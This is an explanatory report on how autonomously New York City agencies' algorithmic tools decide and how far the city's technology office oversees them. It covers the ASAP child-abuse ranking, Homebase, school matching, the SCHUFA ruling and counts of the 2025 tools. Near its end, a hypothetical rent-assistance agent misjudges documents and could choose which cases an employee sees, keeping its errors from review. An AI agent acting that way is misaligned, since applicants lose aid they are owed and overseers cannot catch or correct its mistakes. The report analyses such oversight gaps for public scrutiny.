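# How independently AI systems in city agencies decide, and how far the city's technology office controls them

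## City agencies, the technology office and two kinds of independence

City governments use artificial intelligence (AI) to rank child-protection cases for review, match children to schools, time traffic lights and answer residents' questions about permits. Separate agencies run most of these systems, and a central technology office is responsible for setting rules for them. The claim that city AI operates "independently" can therefore mean either that a program makes decisions with no public employee involved or that an agency runs the program without the central office's knowledge or control.

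New York City has an unusually full public record on both points. It is one of a few cities that publish exactly which algorithms their agencies use, as Vital City pointed out in *AI and the City* (2026). The latest report, the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2026), lists 86 tools from 19 agencies for 2025. The 2022 list had 31 tools from 11 agencies.

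### How a city divides the work

A large city government is more a collection of agencies than a single organisation. Each agency has its own legal duties, budget, staff, records and contracts, all of which matter for AI. The agency that must make a decision also chooses how its staff make it, and the agency that holds the records can build a model from them.

An agency with a few capable analysts could build its own model whether or not its city had a technology office. Analysts at New York's Administration for Children's Services, which investigates reports of child abuse, built one that estimates, on the tenth day of an investigation, how likely the agency is to substantiate an allegation of physical or sexual abuse of the child within the next two years. A quality-assurance unit uses the resulting ranking to choose about 3,000 of the roughly 50,000 investigations each year for extra review.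 According to OTI's report, the agency used no vendor and fed the model only its own administrative records.

Agencies can also get AI systems from outside suppliers. OTI's reporting form has separate categories for paid purchases, free short-term trials, professional services and off-the-shelf products available to anyone. A free trial or a public website may never go through the city's purchasing system.

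Not all of these bodies answer to the mayor. The 58 that took part in the 2025 reporting include the Comptroller, the Public Advocate and the Manhattan borough president, who are each elected separately from the mayor.

A central technology office has two jobs. It provides services, such as running networks, hosting software and fixing things when they break, and it writes rules on security, privacy and the use of new tools. The service role is large in New York. In its chapter of the *Preliminary Mayor's Management Report*, the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation reported spending of $922 million and a staff of about 1,500 for fiscal year 2025. Other agencies sent it 62,222 service requests that year. They were also using 43 percent of the citywide contracts for IT professional services, though this figure does not show how much they buy through their own contracts.

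Supplying a service can give OTI control over how agencies use it. Microsoft's Copilot Chat, an AI assistant, is free to Microsoft's customers but off by default in the part of Microsoft's cloud that OTI hosts, so agency employees working there cannot simply start using it. This setting does not affect tools that an agency runs elsewhere.

### How New York's technology office came about

Mayor Eric Adams created the Office of Technology and Innovation (OTI) on 19 January 2022. Until then, the chief technology officer, the main IT department and the city's data-analytics office worked separately, City & State (2022) reported. Adams complained in the New York City Mayor's Office's *Executive Order 3* (2022) that the city's technology bodies reported to different deputy mayors and ran "in a decentralized manner". His press office announced the consolidation in *Mayor Adams Creates More Efficient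 Government by Consolidating City Tech Agencies* (2022).

Adams renamed the Department of Information Technology and Telecommunications as OTI and moved into it the Office of Data Analytics, the Office of Information Privacy and Cyber Command, which handles digital security. The chief technology officer heads OTI and reports to the first deputy mayor. Adams also abolished the post of Algorithms Management and Policy Officer, which the city had created in November 2019, and gave its work to OTI.

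He gave OTI "authority and oversight" over citywide information technology, security and privacy, but on algorithmic tools its duty is to "guide" agencies in developing, using and assessing them. He also directed all agencies to cooperate with OTI's policies on information technology and to share information on request. How much OTI can compel agencies to do is harder to determine. State auditors have examined the question twice, and in 2023 they found ["incomplete and ad hoc approaches" to AI governance](#) across the agencies.

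*State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (City & State, 2026) reported both that finding and the auditors' later finding that the city had only partly carried out their recommendations.

The arrangement remains in place under Adams's successor, Mayor Zohran Mamdani. On his first day in office, 1 January 2026, Mamdani revoked every order in effect that Adams had issued on or after 26 September 2024 but kept the earlier ones, including OTI's founding order (New York City Mayor's Office, *Executive Order 01*, 2026). The City Council has added a second body, the Office of Algorithmic Accountability, which it established through Local Law 188 of 2025 (intro.nyc, *Local Laws of 2025*).

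### What counts as an algorithmic tool

OTI compiles its yearly list under Local Law 35, which sources date differently. OTI calls it a law of 2021, while Vital City says it passed in 2022, and the city's open dataset, the *Algorithmic Tools Compliance Report*, also uses 2022. According to the clerk's certificate on the New York City Council's *Local Law 35 of 2022* (2022), the council passed the bill on 15 December 2021, the mayor returned it unsigned on 14 January 2022, and it became Local Law 35 of 2022.

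*How NYC government is using AI* (City & State, 2026) gives a third date, 2020, for when the city first had to publish such a list. That fits OTI's testimony in October 2024 that its fifth reporting cycle was under way, which citymeetings.nyc summarised in *Local Law 35 reporting on algorithmic tools* (2024). The first two cycles must then have come before the law, probably under the 2019 order that created the algorithms officer.

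The council defined an algorithmic tool in one long sentence, which OTI breaks into three tests. A tool has to pass all of them.

1. Method: the tool comes from machine learning, AI, predictive analytics or a similar kind of data analysis.
2. Role in decisions: an agency uses it to make decisions, or to help make them, in setting and carrying out policy.
3. Effect on the public: those decisions "materially impact the rights, liberties, benefits, safety or interests of the public".

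OTI illustrates its three tests with examples. An online application form that checks people against eligibility rules in state law fails the first test because nobody derived the rules from data, even though the form helps decide who receives a benefit. A research team's statistical analysis of which clients fare badly, sent to agency leaders, fails the second because the agency does not use it to run anything. A model that predicts which city vehicles will break down fails the third. A chatbot that answers residents' questions passes all three, as does a formula that ranks new clients by their chance of completing a program.

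Under the first of those examples, a program could reject applicants by itself and still stay off the list if it followed fixed rules and had learned nothing from data. A score that a caseworker glances at and ignores belongs on the list. Local Law 35 classifies software by method, use and effect, regardless of whether a person makes the final decision. OTI began asking agencies about that only for the 2025 list.

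The New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026), which orders a study of how such tools affect employees, uses the same definition as the yearly list.

### Two questions that the word "independent" runs together

The first question is about autonomy, meaning how far a tool informs decisions or makes them in place of city staff. OTI grades autonomy in four levels, from tools that only inform an employee to tools that act with no employee stepping in. The second question is about independence from the central technology office. A tool is independent in this sense if the office does not know of it, or knows of it but cannot stop or change it.

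Autonomy is how far a tool decides without the people who work with it. Independence from the technology office concerns the relationship between an agency and that office, and the same issue would arise with a badly kept database. Combining the two gives four cases, illustrated here with invented examples.

| | The office knows of the tool and can stop or change it | The office does not know of the tool, or cannot stop or change it |
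|---|---|---|
| The tool acts without an employee | The technology office runs a chatbot that answers questions about parking permits. No employee reads the answers first. | A parks department subscribes to a service that cancels sports-field bookings when it forecasts heavy rain. The department never tells the technology office. |
| An employee decides | A benefits agency gives caseworkers a score for each applicant's needs. The technology office hosts the software and can turn it off. Caseworkers may ignore the score. | An analyst at a housing agency builds a model that ranks buildings for inspection. A supervisor chooses the buildings. The technology office has never heard of the model. |

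New York's MyCity Chatbot belonged in the top left cell because it acted alone but was fully within OTI's control. Starting in September 2023, it answered questions from residents and business owners without an employee's involvement, and OTI labelled it fully autonomous. The chatbot was OTI's own project, which the office ran using technology from Microsoft. In 2025 its content grew to include articles from 311, the city's information service. The city shut it down in February 2026.

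Real examples for the bottom right cell are harder to find, because OTI's list won't include a tool that OTI has never seen. The housing analyst in the table could build one with only the agency's inspection records and a standard statistical method. Every Monday the supervisor reads the ranked list, moves some buildings up and strikes others out, so a person makes every decision. The agency should probably report the model under Local Law 35, since it resembles examples that OTI says qualify, but the people involved may not think of it as AI. The council also exempted spreadsheets used for basic processes, so an analyst who kept the ranking in one might believe in good faith that the law did not apply.

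OTI may also know about a tool without having the power to stop its use. The Comptroller's office has used Google Translate since January 2014 to translate its website and printed materials, and it labels the tool fully autonomous. The office first took part in the reporting for 2025, so the tool is now on OTI's list. It is much less clear whether OTI could order the Comptroller, who is separately elected, to stop using it.

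The two kinds of independence could still go together in practice. If nobody at the centre reviews a tool, nobody there asks the agency to keep a person in charge of it, and over time the agency may let the software act alone. Testing this claim about how agencies behave would require a count of tools in all four cells, but OTI's list can supply counts only for the tools OTI knows about.

The two kinds of independence also need different remedies. If an employee had to approve each of the parks department's cancellations, the technology office would still know no more about the service than before, and registering the service with the office would not put an employee into the process.

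### What evidence would answer each question

Finding out whether a tool acts without a person requires looking at individual cases. Useful records show the tool's output, what the employee then did, what happened to the resident, and how often employees departed from the output. A description of the work process also helps, because it shows whether anything can take effect before an employee approves it. An agency's own label for the tool is weaker evidence but a reasonable place to start.

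Evidence of independence from the office lies mostly outside the tool. An investigator would compare the office's list with records that agencies keep for other purposes, such as payments, contracts and network traffic, and look for tools missing from the list, since omissions can't be found from the list alone. For 2025, 39 of the 58 participating agencies reported no tools, including the Department of Buildings, the Department of Finance and the Housing Authority. An agency that reported none may have no AI, may have only AI that fails one of the three tests, or may have missed something. It may also have withheld information lawfully, because the council told agencies not to disclose anything that would endanger public safety or interfere with an active investigation. The best evidence of control would be a record of the office telling an agency to change or stop a tool, and of whether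 the agency did it.

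## When a tool counts as making the decision

Most outsiders can judge a tool's autonomy only by the label its agency has given it. OTI defines four levels of autonomy in the appendix to its list for 2025. It illustrates all four with the same imaginary program, which scores how much a resident needs supportive services. Only the office procedure around the score changes from one level to the next.

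| Level | What the tool may do | OTI's example | The OECD's name for the level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informative | It does not act on its output, which the employee may use or ignore. | A case manager sees the score along with other information and may disregard it. | No-action autonomy ("human support") |
| Supervised | It acts only with an employee's explicit permission. | The case manager either locks in the score or enters a different rating. | Low ("human-in-the-loop") |
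| Monitored | It acts unless an employee overrides it. | The score stands unless a manager replaces it and records the reason. | Medium ("human-on-the-loop") |
| Fully autonomous | It acts without any employee stepping in. | The program enrols every resident whose score meets a threshold. | High ("human-out-of-the-loop") |

A quick way to classify a tool is to ask what happens if the employee does nothing. The output of a monitored or fully autonomous tool takes effect, while that of an informative or supervised tool does not. The step from supervised to monitored is therefore the most important, because after it an output can take effect just because an employee was busy or inattentive.

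OTI took the scale from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy democracies. The OECD borrowed it from a 1987 work on aviation and published it in 2022 in a framework for classifying AI systems.

People who apply the scale often disagree. In a 2021 survey, the OECD asked volunteers to classify one of seven AI systems, and 151 finished the survey. The question on autonomy had three possible answers, and on average only 56 percent of respondents gave the same one. For a credit-scoring system, no answer got more than half of the responses. The OECD's own experts were also inconsistent about that system, rating its autonomy "low" in the framework and "medium" in the OECD's launch slides, *Enabling effective AI policies* (2022). However, OECD (2022) found that most participants in another test graded autonomy accurately for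 all but two of the systems.

How independently a credit scoring tool decides depends on what the bank does with the score, and nobody can learn that from a description of the software. Several of New York's tools are hard to grade for the same reason.

### Ranking child-abuse investigations

The Administration for Children's Services (ACS) labels its Accelerated Safety Analysis Protocol (ASAP) "informative." Its quality-assurance unit uses this model's ranking to choose investigations for extra review. The model estimates each child's likelihood of future severe harm, and an investigation's score is the highest estimate among the children involved. According to OTI's list, ACS doesn't show the scores to the reviewers or the investigators.

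Whether the label "informative" fits depends on which decision is meant. Staff decide what happens to a family, and they can't simply go along with the score because they never see it. For that decision, the label is fair, or even overstates the model's role.

The unit has room for only about 6 percent of investigations, so a family's place in the tool's ranking determines whether it gets the extra review. An informative tool leaves an employee free to disregard its output, but ACS doesn't describe any employee removing cases from the list or adding others. For this decision, the tool seems monitored if someone can change the list and fully autonomous otherwise.

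ACS intended early on to keep the scores from frontline staff. The Imprint, a news outlet that covers child welfare, reported that an ACS official said caseworkers would have no access to the tool. Withholding the scores keeps caseworkers from being swayed by them, but it works less well for reviewers, who can infer that any case sent to them through the model ranked high.

How much the selection matters to a family depends on what a review involves. In OTI's list, ACS describes it as a check for gaps in required documentation and practice, which the reviewers then raise with the field office. The Markup's *The NYC Algorithm Deciding Which Families Are Under Watch for Child Abuse* (2025) reports that a senior specialist may also call a meeting with the investigators and direct them to take steps they might otherwise have skipped. An ACS spokesperson, Marisa Kaufman, told the outlet that these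 steps can include interviews with relatives, referrals to services and consultations with the agency's family-court lawyers.

The Markup also obtained ACS's internal audit of the model. The audited version used 279 variables, including the family's neighbourhood, the mother's age and the number of siblings. It did not use race directly, but the auditors acknowledged that some variables, such as geography, could partly serve as proxies for race. Lawyers who defend parents said they see no mention of the tool in the case files they receive. ACS does not tell families, their lawyers or its own caseworkers when the model has flagged a case.

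Some of these details may be out of date, because ACS has since retrained the model that The Markup described, which was built on cases from 2013 and 2014. The retrained model uses about 815,000 observations from investigations closed between 2012 and 2022, and ACS now describes its inputs only as the agency's own records of past and current child-welfare involvement. The worry about race remains, because families that ACS has investigated more often will have more past involvement for the model to count. In *Testimony to the New York City Council*, ACS commissioner Jess Dannhauser (2026) said that a Black child was eight times more likely than a White child to be the subject of a report and investigation in 2024.

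Kaufman conceded that no predictive tool is free of bias and said ACS checks whether the model performs similarly across racial groups. She also said that staff, never a machine, decide on interventions. The audit offers ACS some support, since the model was better at identifying past cases that ended in harm than the agency's older criteria, such as whether the child was under one year old.

The auditors also wrote that the model's predictions were "more likely to be incorrect than correct". Both findings can be true because severe harm is rare. If it followed 2 percent of all investigations but 20 percent of those at the top of the list, the ranking would be ten times better than picking cases at random, but the prediction would still be wrong for four out of five families on the list.

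Nobody knows whether the extra review helps. Kaufman said that ACS had not studied its effect on how cases end and that an experiment was not feasible. Randomly denying reviews to high-risk cases would be hard to defend. But because the unit can review only a limited number of cases, ACS could compare those just above the cut-off with those just below, which should be very similar apart from the review.

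The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, treats ASAP as a case of ["automated decision-making by the government"](#). ACS, by contrast, sees no need for public oversight of its algorithms because they only prioritise cases for staff to review, according to Defector's *New York's Use of AI for Family Policing*. The two are largely talking about different decisions, EFF about which families get closer scrutiny and ACS about what is decided afterwards.

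ACS has two other ranking models with different labels. The one it calls supervised lists families whose planning conferences might benefit from a specialist. The one it calls monitored ranks family service programs by the average risk of the families they took on, so that ACS can judge the programs' performance fairly. Models with similar mathematics can reasonably have different labels, since the level depends on what staff do with the ranking. But the conference model's label is puzzling, because senior staff use the list to help them assign specialists, which sounds a lot like OTI's definition of an informative tool.

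### Points for help with housing

Homebase, a program of the Department of Social Services, tries to keep households out of homeless shelters. Applicants answer questions on topics such as their age, work, evictions, recent moves and past homelessness, and each answer is worth a number of points. Applicants who reach a threshold qualify for the full service, which can include money and a case manager, and the others get a brief one. The department labels the questionnaire "monitored."

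In OTI's example of a monitored tool, a manager may replace the score at will as long as the reason is recorded. Homebase workers, by contrast, can override only a limited number of results, and they need a supervisor's permission each time.

An applicant might score six points when the threshold is seven, even though the worker has learned that the cousin the applicant is staying with wants her out by Friday, which none of the questions covered. If the supervisor agrees and the program has overrides left, the worker can put her through to the full service. If the overrides have run out, the worker cannot change the result, and the questionnaire is fully autonomous for this applicant. Homebase also differs from a supervised tool, which acts only with a person's approval, because the worker needs approval to depart from the software's result.

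The department did this because its research showed that staff could not accurately predict who would enter a shelter. If workers' predictions are less accurate than the points, free use of overrides would tend to move help away from the households most likely to need it. That is a good argument against routine overrides, but it is weaker for the woman in the example, because research on staff's overall accuracy doesn't show that they are wrong when they know something important that the questionnaire missed. The points also go out of date. When the department updated them in 2023, it used Homebase data from 2013 to 2016.

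### Matching pupils to schools

NYC Public Schools also labels its centralised admissions software "monitored". The software assigns places from classes for three-year-olds up to high school, using the Gale-Shapley deferred acceptance algorithm. Families rank schools by preference, and each school has its own ranking of applicants, which may depend on priority groups, grades or a lottery number.

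Here is an invented example with three pupils and three schools that have one seat each.

| Pupil | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | East | West | North |
| Ben | East | North | West |
| Chloe | West | East | North |

East's order of applicants is Chloe, Ben, Ana. West's is Ana, Chloe, Ben. North's order turns out not to matter. The software then works in rounds:

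1. Ana and Ben apply to East, and Chloe applies to West. East prefers Ben to Ana, so it provisionally holds the seat for Ben and rejects Ana. West holds its seat for Chloe.
2. Ana applies to her second choice, West. West prefers her to Chloe, so it takes Ana and drops Chloe.
3. Chloe applies to East, which prefers her to Ben and drops him.
4. Ben applies to North, which has a free seat. Every pupil now has a place, so the software stops and the provisional places become final.

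All three pupils end up with their second choice. A sympathetic official might notice that Ana and Chloe would both get their first choice if they swapped, and that Ben would be no worse off at North. But Ben also wanted East and comes before Ana in East's order, so his parents could fairly ask why she got the seat.

Overriding a match is awkward because favouring one child can break the rules for another. In its entry on the tool, NYC Public Schools does not say who may change a match or on what grounds. Once families have ranked schools and officials have set the priorities and the number of seats, no person considers whether Ana should go to West. The software has no discretion either, since a clerk following the same steps on paper would reach the same result. The software decides where each child is offered a place if deciding only means settling the outcome, but not if deciding requires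 judgement.

The MySchools admissions website also shows pupils an icon that rates their chance of an offer from a high school as high, medium or low. NYC Public Schools labels this feature fully autonomous, presumably because no employee is involved when the icon appears. The feature ranks higher on the autonomy scale than the software that assigns the seats, because the scale measures how little employees are involved and does not account for what is at stake.

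### Traffic lights and a help desk

Midtown in Motion fits its label better. The Department of Transportation has used it since 2011 in Manhattan, from First to Ninth Avenue and from 34th to 57th Street. Sensors record how long vehicles take to travel through the area. The software sorts congestion into four classes, from light to heavy, and chooses the signal timing along the avenues to match. The department labels the tool "monitored," and OTI's examples of monitored tools include a signal pattern that takes effect automatically but that an employee can interrupt at any time.

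The department calls the output a "recommended" signal plan, which could mean that somebody approves the plan before it takes effect. If so, the system should be labeled "supervised". Such approval seems unlikely for a system that runs continuously, but the description doesn't rule it out.

Letting a tool act first and correcting it later is reasonable for traffic lights. An engineer who steps in can fix the next signal change but can't undo the earlier delay, which is small and spread over many drivers. The same arrangement would be far riskier for a tool that stopped a family's benefits, since the family might miss its rent before anyone noticed the error.

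No single label fits Eureka!, the chatbot that answers first when staff or parents contact the NYC Public Schools IT service desk. It can reset a password, open a support ticket, check on a ticket or give information. It handles about 1,500 calls and 300 web inquiries a day, and completes about 30 percent of the calls and 10 percent of the web inquiries without an employee. Together, those are about 480 of 1,800 daily contacts, or 27 percent. The chatbot passes the rest to staff.

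NYC Public Schools classifies Eureka! as monitored, but neither group of contacts fits the definition well. In the 480 contacts, the tool acts without an employee intervening, which is full autonomy. In the other 1,320 or so, a person takes over. Callers can ask for a live agent at any time, which is a useful safeguard, but OTI defines a monitored tool as one an employee can override.

The Department of Youth and Community Development labels its chatbot fully autonomous, although it only chooses among prewritten answers. Eureka! has a lower autonomy label, even though it can change someone's password. Grading each task a tool performs would be more accurate than giving the whole tool one grade.

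### Can a score be the decision?

ACS defends ASAP by saying that the model only sets priorities and that people make the decisions. SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, made a similar defence before the European Union's highest court and lost.

A bank refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after receiving negative information about her from the credit bureau SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and told it to delete entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its method but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions. She complained to the regional data protection authority, which sided with SCHUFA, and then went to court in Wiesbaden. That court referred questions to the Court of Justice of the European Union, which ruled in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually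 known as the SCHUFA ruling.

The case was about how to interpret Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. The article gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, that the person explicitly consents to, or that the law authorises with suitable safeguards. The Court had not interpreted the article before, according to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023).

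The argument that the score is itself the decision can be set out in five steps:

1. Article 22 covers any decision that software makes alone and that significantly affects a person.
2. Software alone produces the score.
3. The bank relies on the score so heavily that a low one leads to a refusal "in almost all cases", in the Court's words, which appear in Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*.
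4. A score with that much influence significantly affects the applicant, even though the bank issues the refusal.
5. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant could not get an explanation from anyone. SCHUFA would not owe her one because it had decided nothing, and the bank could not give her one because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

The Court concluded that producing the score is an automated decision if the organisation receiving it "draws strongly" on it when dealing with the person. According to the National Law Review, the Court rejected SCHUFA's claim that any harm comes from the independent decision of whoever uses the score.

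The argument depends mostly on the third step, which is a claim about how people behave. If the bank's staff regularly lent to people with low scores, the software would not be making a decision, even if it produced the same scores. Inspecting the software alone therefore cannot show whether it makes decisions.

The GDPR does not govern New York's agencies, but the reasoning can still be applied to their tools. Homebase fits easily because its points nearly always determine whether a household gets the full service, which matters a great deal to the household. ASAP is less clear because, although its ranking seems to determine who gets a review, people could reasonably disagree about whether a review is a significant effect. The effect is minor if reviewers only check paperwork, but serious if the review leads investigators to question a child's relatives.

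The gap in the fifth step is similar for ASAP in practice, even though ACS holds both the model and the family's file and has no outside supplier's trade secrets to protect. The caseworker who visits the family can't explain the model's part in the case, because nobody has told the caseworker that the model was involved.

The main objection is that advice is not a decision. A homebuyer may follow a surveyor's advice nearly every time and still be the one who decides. Treating the advice as the decision could also let officials blame the score for a refusal that they signed. This is a real danger, but the Court's reasoning does not require anyone to excuse them, since the person who produced the score and the person who relied on it can each owe an explanation.

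Austrian courts have disagreed about this objection. The public employment service, the AMS, developed a system that scored job seekers' labour-market prospects. The data protection authority banned it in August 2020, and the Federal Administrative Court overturned the ban that December. On 21 December 2023, two weeks after the SCHUFA ruling, the Supreme Administrative Court sent the case back. Ferrari Zumbini and Monaco (2025) analyse that judgment together with SCHUFA. According to the employers' organisation IOE, the judges thought the algorithm played a decisive role in counselling and could limit people's opportunities.

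The lower court then accepted the objection, holding on 1 September 2025 that the system did not make prohibited automated decisions because the advisers kept full authority to decide and could override it, according to Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025). PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22* gives more of the court's reasons: advisers were trained to assess job prospects themselves, they always interviewed the job seeker first, and they could correct the score without the system then overwriting the correction.

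Eurofound says that the ruling supports the continued use of the system, but The International's *AMS Wins Legal Battle Over Scrapped Job-Matching Tool* reports that the AMS had to delete all the data in 2020 and that the project is over. The project's end also limits the ruling as evidence. The judges could consider the powers that advisers had, but no new cases will show how often advisers use them.

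In the same month, Austria's data protection authority reached the opposite result on a credit score. In a case that began with a consumer's online application, it prohibited the credit bureau KSV1870 from calculating and passing on a complainant's score for use in an automated decision without the person's consent, according to datenschutz notizen's *Automated Credit Scoring Under Scrutiny in Europe*. The two outcomes are compatible because the AMS had put a trained adviser between the score and its effect.

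Homebase would have more difficulty than the AMS did under the Austrian court's standard. Its workers also deal with applicants in person, but they cannot correct a score on their own authority. ASAP's reviewers examine a case without seeing its score, which makes their review about as independent as a person's can be, but ACS does not describe anyone who independently chooses which cases they examine. Formal authority also does not settle whether people decide independently, since those who are free to disagree with a score may rarely do so.

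### Agents that take many small steps

All of these tools produce one main output at a time, such as a ranking, a score or a signal plan. An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal through a series of steps, choosing each step based on the results so far. Today's agents usually run on a language model that can operate other software. Agents are hard to place on OTI's scale because a single case can involve dozens of outputs.

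A tool's level of autonomy depends on more than its language model. In its launch slides, the OECD rated GPT-3, an early text generator, as having low autonomy because a person still had to act on the text. Once an agency connects a similar model to its email and case files, the system can send a message to a resident or change a record without human action.

Suppose a city agency uses an agent to process applications for help with rent. The agent reads a woman's application and looks up her income. It classifies her payslip as illegible and emails her a request for another within ten days. When no reply arrives, it marks the file incomplete and drafts a refusal. An employee has to approve every refusal, so the agency labels the agent "supervised".

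The employee opens the file, sees that a document is missing and the deadline has passed, and correctly approves the refusal based on that file. But the agent may have rejected a legible payslip or sent the email to an old address. No employee was involved when it rejected the payslip, chose the address or started the ten-day clock, and those steps had more or less settled the outcome before she looked. The SCHUFA argument applies here too, but the preparatory work and the final decision now happen inside one agency, and the employee may not realise that there was anything earlier to question. To check those earlier steps, she would need a record of each one as well as the finished file.

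Small errors also add up. If an agent takes 20 steps and each has an independent 1 percent chance of going wrong, about 18 percent of cases will contain at least one error. Real errors are seldom independent, and an agent may catch some of its own, so the true figure could be higher or lower. The OECD warned in 2022 that although combining several models in one system often improves accuracy, it can also make it easier for errors to spread and multiply.

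Requiring permission for every step would bring the agent back under supervision, but would lose most of the time it was supposed to save. A more practical rule is to separately grade each step that changes something for the resident, such as starting a deadline, closing a file or refusing money. Looking up an income record changes nothing for her, so it can reasonably run without permission.

The agency should also decide in advance which of these steps need an employee. Eureka! already passes some calls to staff and finishes others itself, which is fairly harmless when the caller has forgotten a password. If the rent agent could choose in the same way which cases to show an employee, it might never show anyone the payslip it had wrongly judged illegible.

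## What New York agencies report about the autonomy of 86 tools

Agencies describe none of the 86 tools on New York's 2025 list as an agent of this kind. Most of the tools are simpler, and each has one of the four autonomy labels.

The autonomy labels are new, so there are no earlier ones to compare them with. The New York City Office of Technology and Innovation (OTI) added the question about autonomy after four public meetings in Queens libraries in the summer of 2025, each attended by 10 to 30 people. Local Law 35 does not require the question, so OTI could drop it next year without breaking the law. According to a summary by the NYC Municipal Library, which collects the city's official reports, the yearly list must contain each tool's name, purpose, data, use, vendor involvement and starting date.

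### Why the list grew

Agencies listed 31 tools for 2022, 46 for 2023, 55 for 2024 and 86 for 2025. The latest rise, 56 percent, is the largest so far. When state auditors reported on the city's AI governance in August 2026, OTI's spokesperson, Ray Legendre, responded by citing the record number of tools, according to City & State (2026).

The list grew by 31 tools in 2025, both because agencies used more AI and because they reported more of what they already had. Agencies first used 28 of the 86 tools that year. Comparing each agency's entries with its 2024 total shows that at least eight others were already in use but missing from the 2024 list, and that at least five tools on that list are absent from the 2025 list. These figures account for the whole increase.

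Some of the late additions come from the Comptroller's office, which had not taken part before, and from the Campaign Finance Board and the Department of Youth and Community Development, which both reported no tools for 2024. The youth department's chatbot, however, dates from September 2020.

The New York City Office of Technology and Innovation (OTI) also widened its guidance for the 2024 list, telling agencies that software which creates, transforms or edits information for the public has a material effect on the public. This helps explain why Photoshop is now on a list of tools that make or assist decisions. Asking more agencies to take part made less difference at first. Twelve joined for 2024, bringing the total to 56, but the twelve listed only one tool between them, an image generator at the Commission on Racial Equity. Another two joined for 2025.

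The total of 86 is uncertain. City & State's round-up of the 2025 list includes a Department of Environmental Protection tool that assesses residents' photos and videos of illegally idling vehicles, but OTI's PDF lists that tool for 2024 and not for 2025. The PDF prints the department's Microsoft Copilot entry twice, so the idling tool may have been left out through an editing mistake. But OTI's summary counts five tools for the department, which matches the PDF once the duplicate is removed.

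### The count by level

OTI publishes no totals for the four levels. Counting the entries in the PDF, with the repeated Copilot entry counted once, gives these figures:

| Level | Tools | Of which first used in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Informative | 40 | 17 |
| Supervised | 23 | 6 |
| Monitored | 11 | 3 |
| Fully autonomous | 12 | 2 |
| Total | 86 | 28 |

OTI last updated the open dataset of these entries, the *Algorithmic Tools Compliance Report*, on 10 April 2026. The PDF came out in March, so its counts could differ slightly from the dataset's.

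If the labels are right, an employee must act before the output of 63 tools has any effect, and the output of the other 23 can take effect on its own. A smaller share of the newer tools are monitored or fully autonomous, at 5 of the 28 that agencies first used in 2025, compared with 18 of the 58 older ones. Many of the new tools are general office software, such as Copilot and Canva, whose output staff can edit before using it. Software for writing, design, video or transcription makes up 14 of the 40 informative tools.

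The informative group also includes some of the tools that could harm people most. It contains all ten tools from the Police Department, the Fire Department, the Department of Investigation and the medical examiner, including three facial recognition systems, a gunshot detection system, and STRmix, which helps forensic analysts interpret DNA from several people in one sample. The facial recognition systems produce possible matches that a person then examines, so they fit OTI's definition of "informative". But a wrong match could still lead investigators to consider someone they otherwise wouldn't have.

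One of those ten labels is questionable. The Fire Department uses an algorithm to work out the order in which to search areas of the city for an ambulance. It loads that order into its dispatch system, which uses it to select an ambulance. The department calls the selection a recommendation but does not say whether a dispatcher has to accept it before the ambulance goes. If the ambulance goes unless the dispatcher objects, the tool is monitored.

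### The twelve fully autonomous tools

Most of the tools in the highest category turn speech into text or one language into another.

| What the tools do | Tools and the offices that use them |
|---|---|
| Caption or transcribe speech (5) | Zoom at the Campaign Finance Board, the Mayor's Office of Media and Entertainment, and OTI; AppTek at the Mayor's Office of Media and Entertainment; Webex at the Mayor's Office of Contract Services |
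| Translate text (2) | Google Translate at OTI and at the Comptroller's office |
| Answer questions (3) | The MyCity Chatbot at OTI; the youth department's chatbot; the Algebra Teaching Assistant at NYC Public Schools |
| Detect floods (1) | FloodVision at the Department of Environmental Protection |
| Show pupils their admission odds (1) | The MySchools feature at NYC Public Schools |

OTI, the city's technology office, reported three of the twelve tools that act without an employee, more than any other agency, so it knows about at least some of them.

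None of the twelve tools grants or refuses anything. OTI's examples of full autonomy include a program that enrols residents in a service and a chatbot that approves permits, but no agency listed anything like them. Other city software may still turn people down by itself, since the list leaves out programs that only apply fixed rules.

The admission odds probably come closest to affecting who gets something. In a limited pilot in 2025, NYC Public Schools told some eighth-graders they had a high chance of getting into a high-performing school, to encourage them to apply. That could help a pupil who had underestimated her chances. A misleading "low" rating could persuade her to leave out a school that would have taken her, without any employee having spoken to her about it.

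The main risk with the translation and captioning tools is that they get words wrong. Someone who doesn't know English and reads the city's website through Google Translate can't easily check the translation against the original, and could lose a benefit if a deadline is mistranslated. As an alternative to automatic captions, the Campaign Finance Board provides captions typed by a person at two of its three kinds of public meeting, and the Office of Media and Entertainment provides them on request.

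Only two of these tools, Webex transcription and FloodVision, were new in 2025. OTI has used Google Translate on the city's website since 2013.

### Why a count of tools misleads

In citymeetings.nyc's *Q&A on Local Law 35 reporting timeline and requirements* (2024), OTI confirmed to the City Council that agencies must report any tool they used even once during the year. The Department of Environmental Protection used Google's Gemini once, to make part of an icon for a mobile app about noise. Gemini counts as one tool, as does the youth department's chatbot, which receives about 2,100 requests a day.

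A tool can be counted even if it has mostly stopped working. The health department says it uses a program daily to look for signs of food poisoning in Yelp restaurant reviews. In the same entry, the department reports that the program has received no data since 31 January 2025, so it could have processed new reviews for only about a month of the year that the list covers.

The bigger distortion is in the supervised group. Thirteen of its 23 tools are programs that the health department's Public Health Laboratory uses to analyse genetic sequences. One converts electrical signals from a sequencing machine into the letters of the genetic code. Several line up the resulting fragments against a known genome, and others work out how closely samples are related, which helps the laboratory identify an outbreak. Scientists use the programs as successive steps in the same kinds of analysis. Two, for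 example, are intermediate steps in the same workflow for tracking COVID-19 variants in wastewater.

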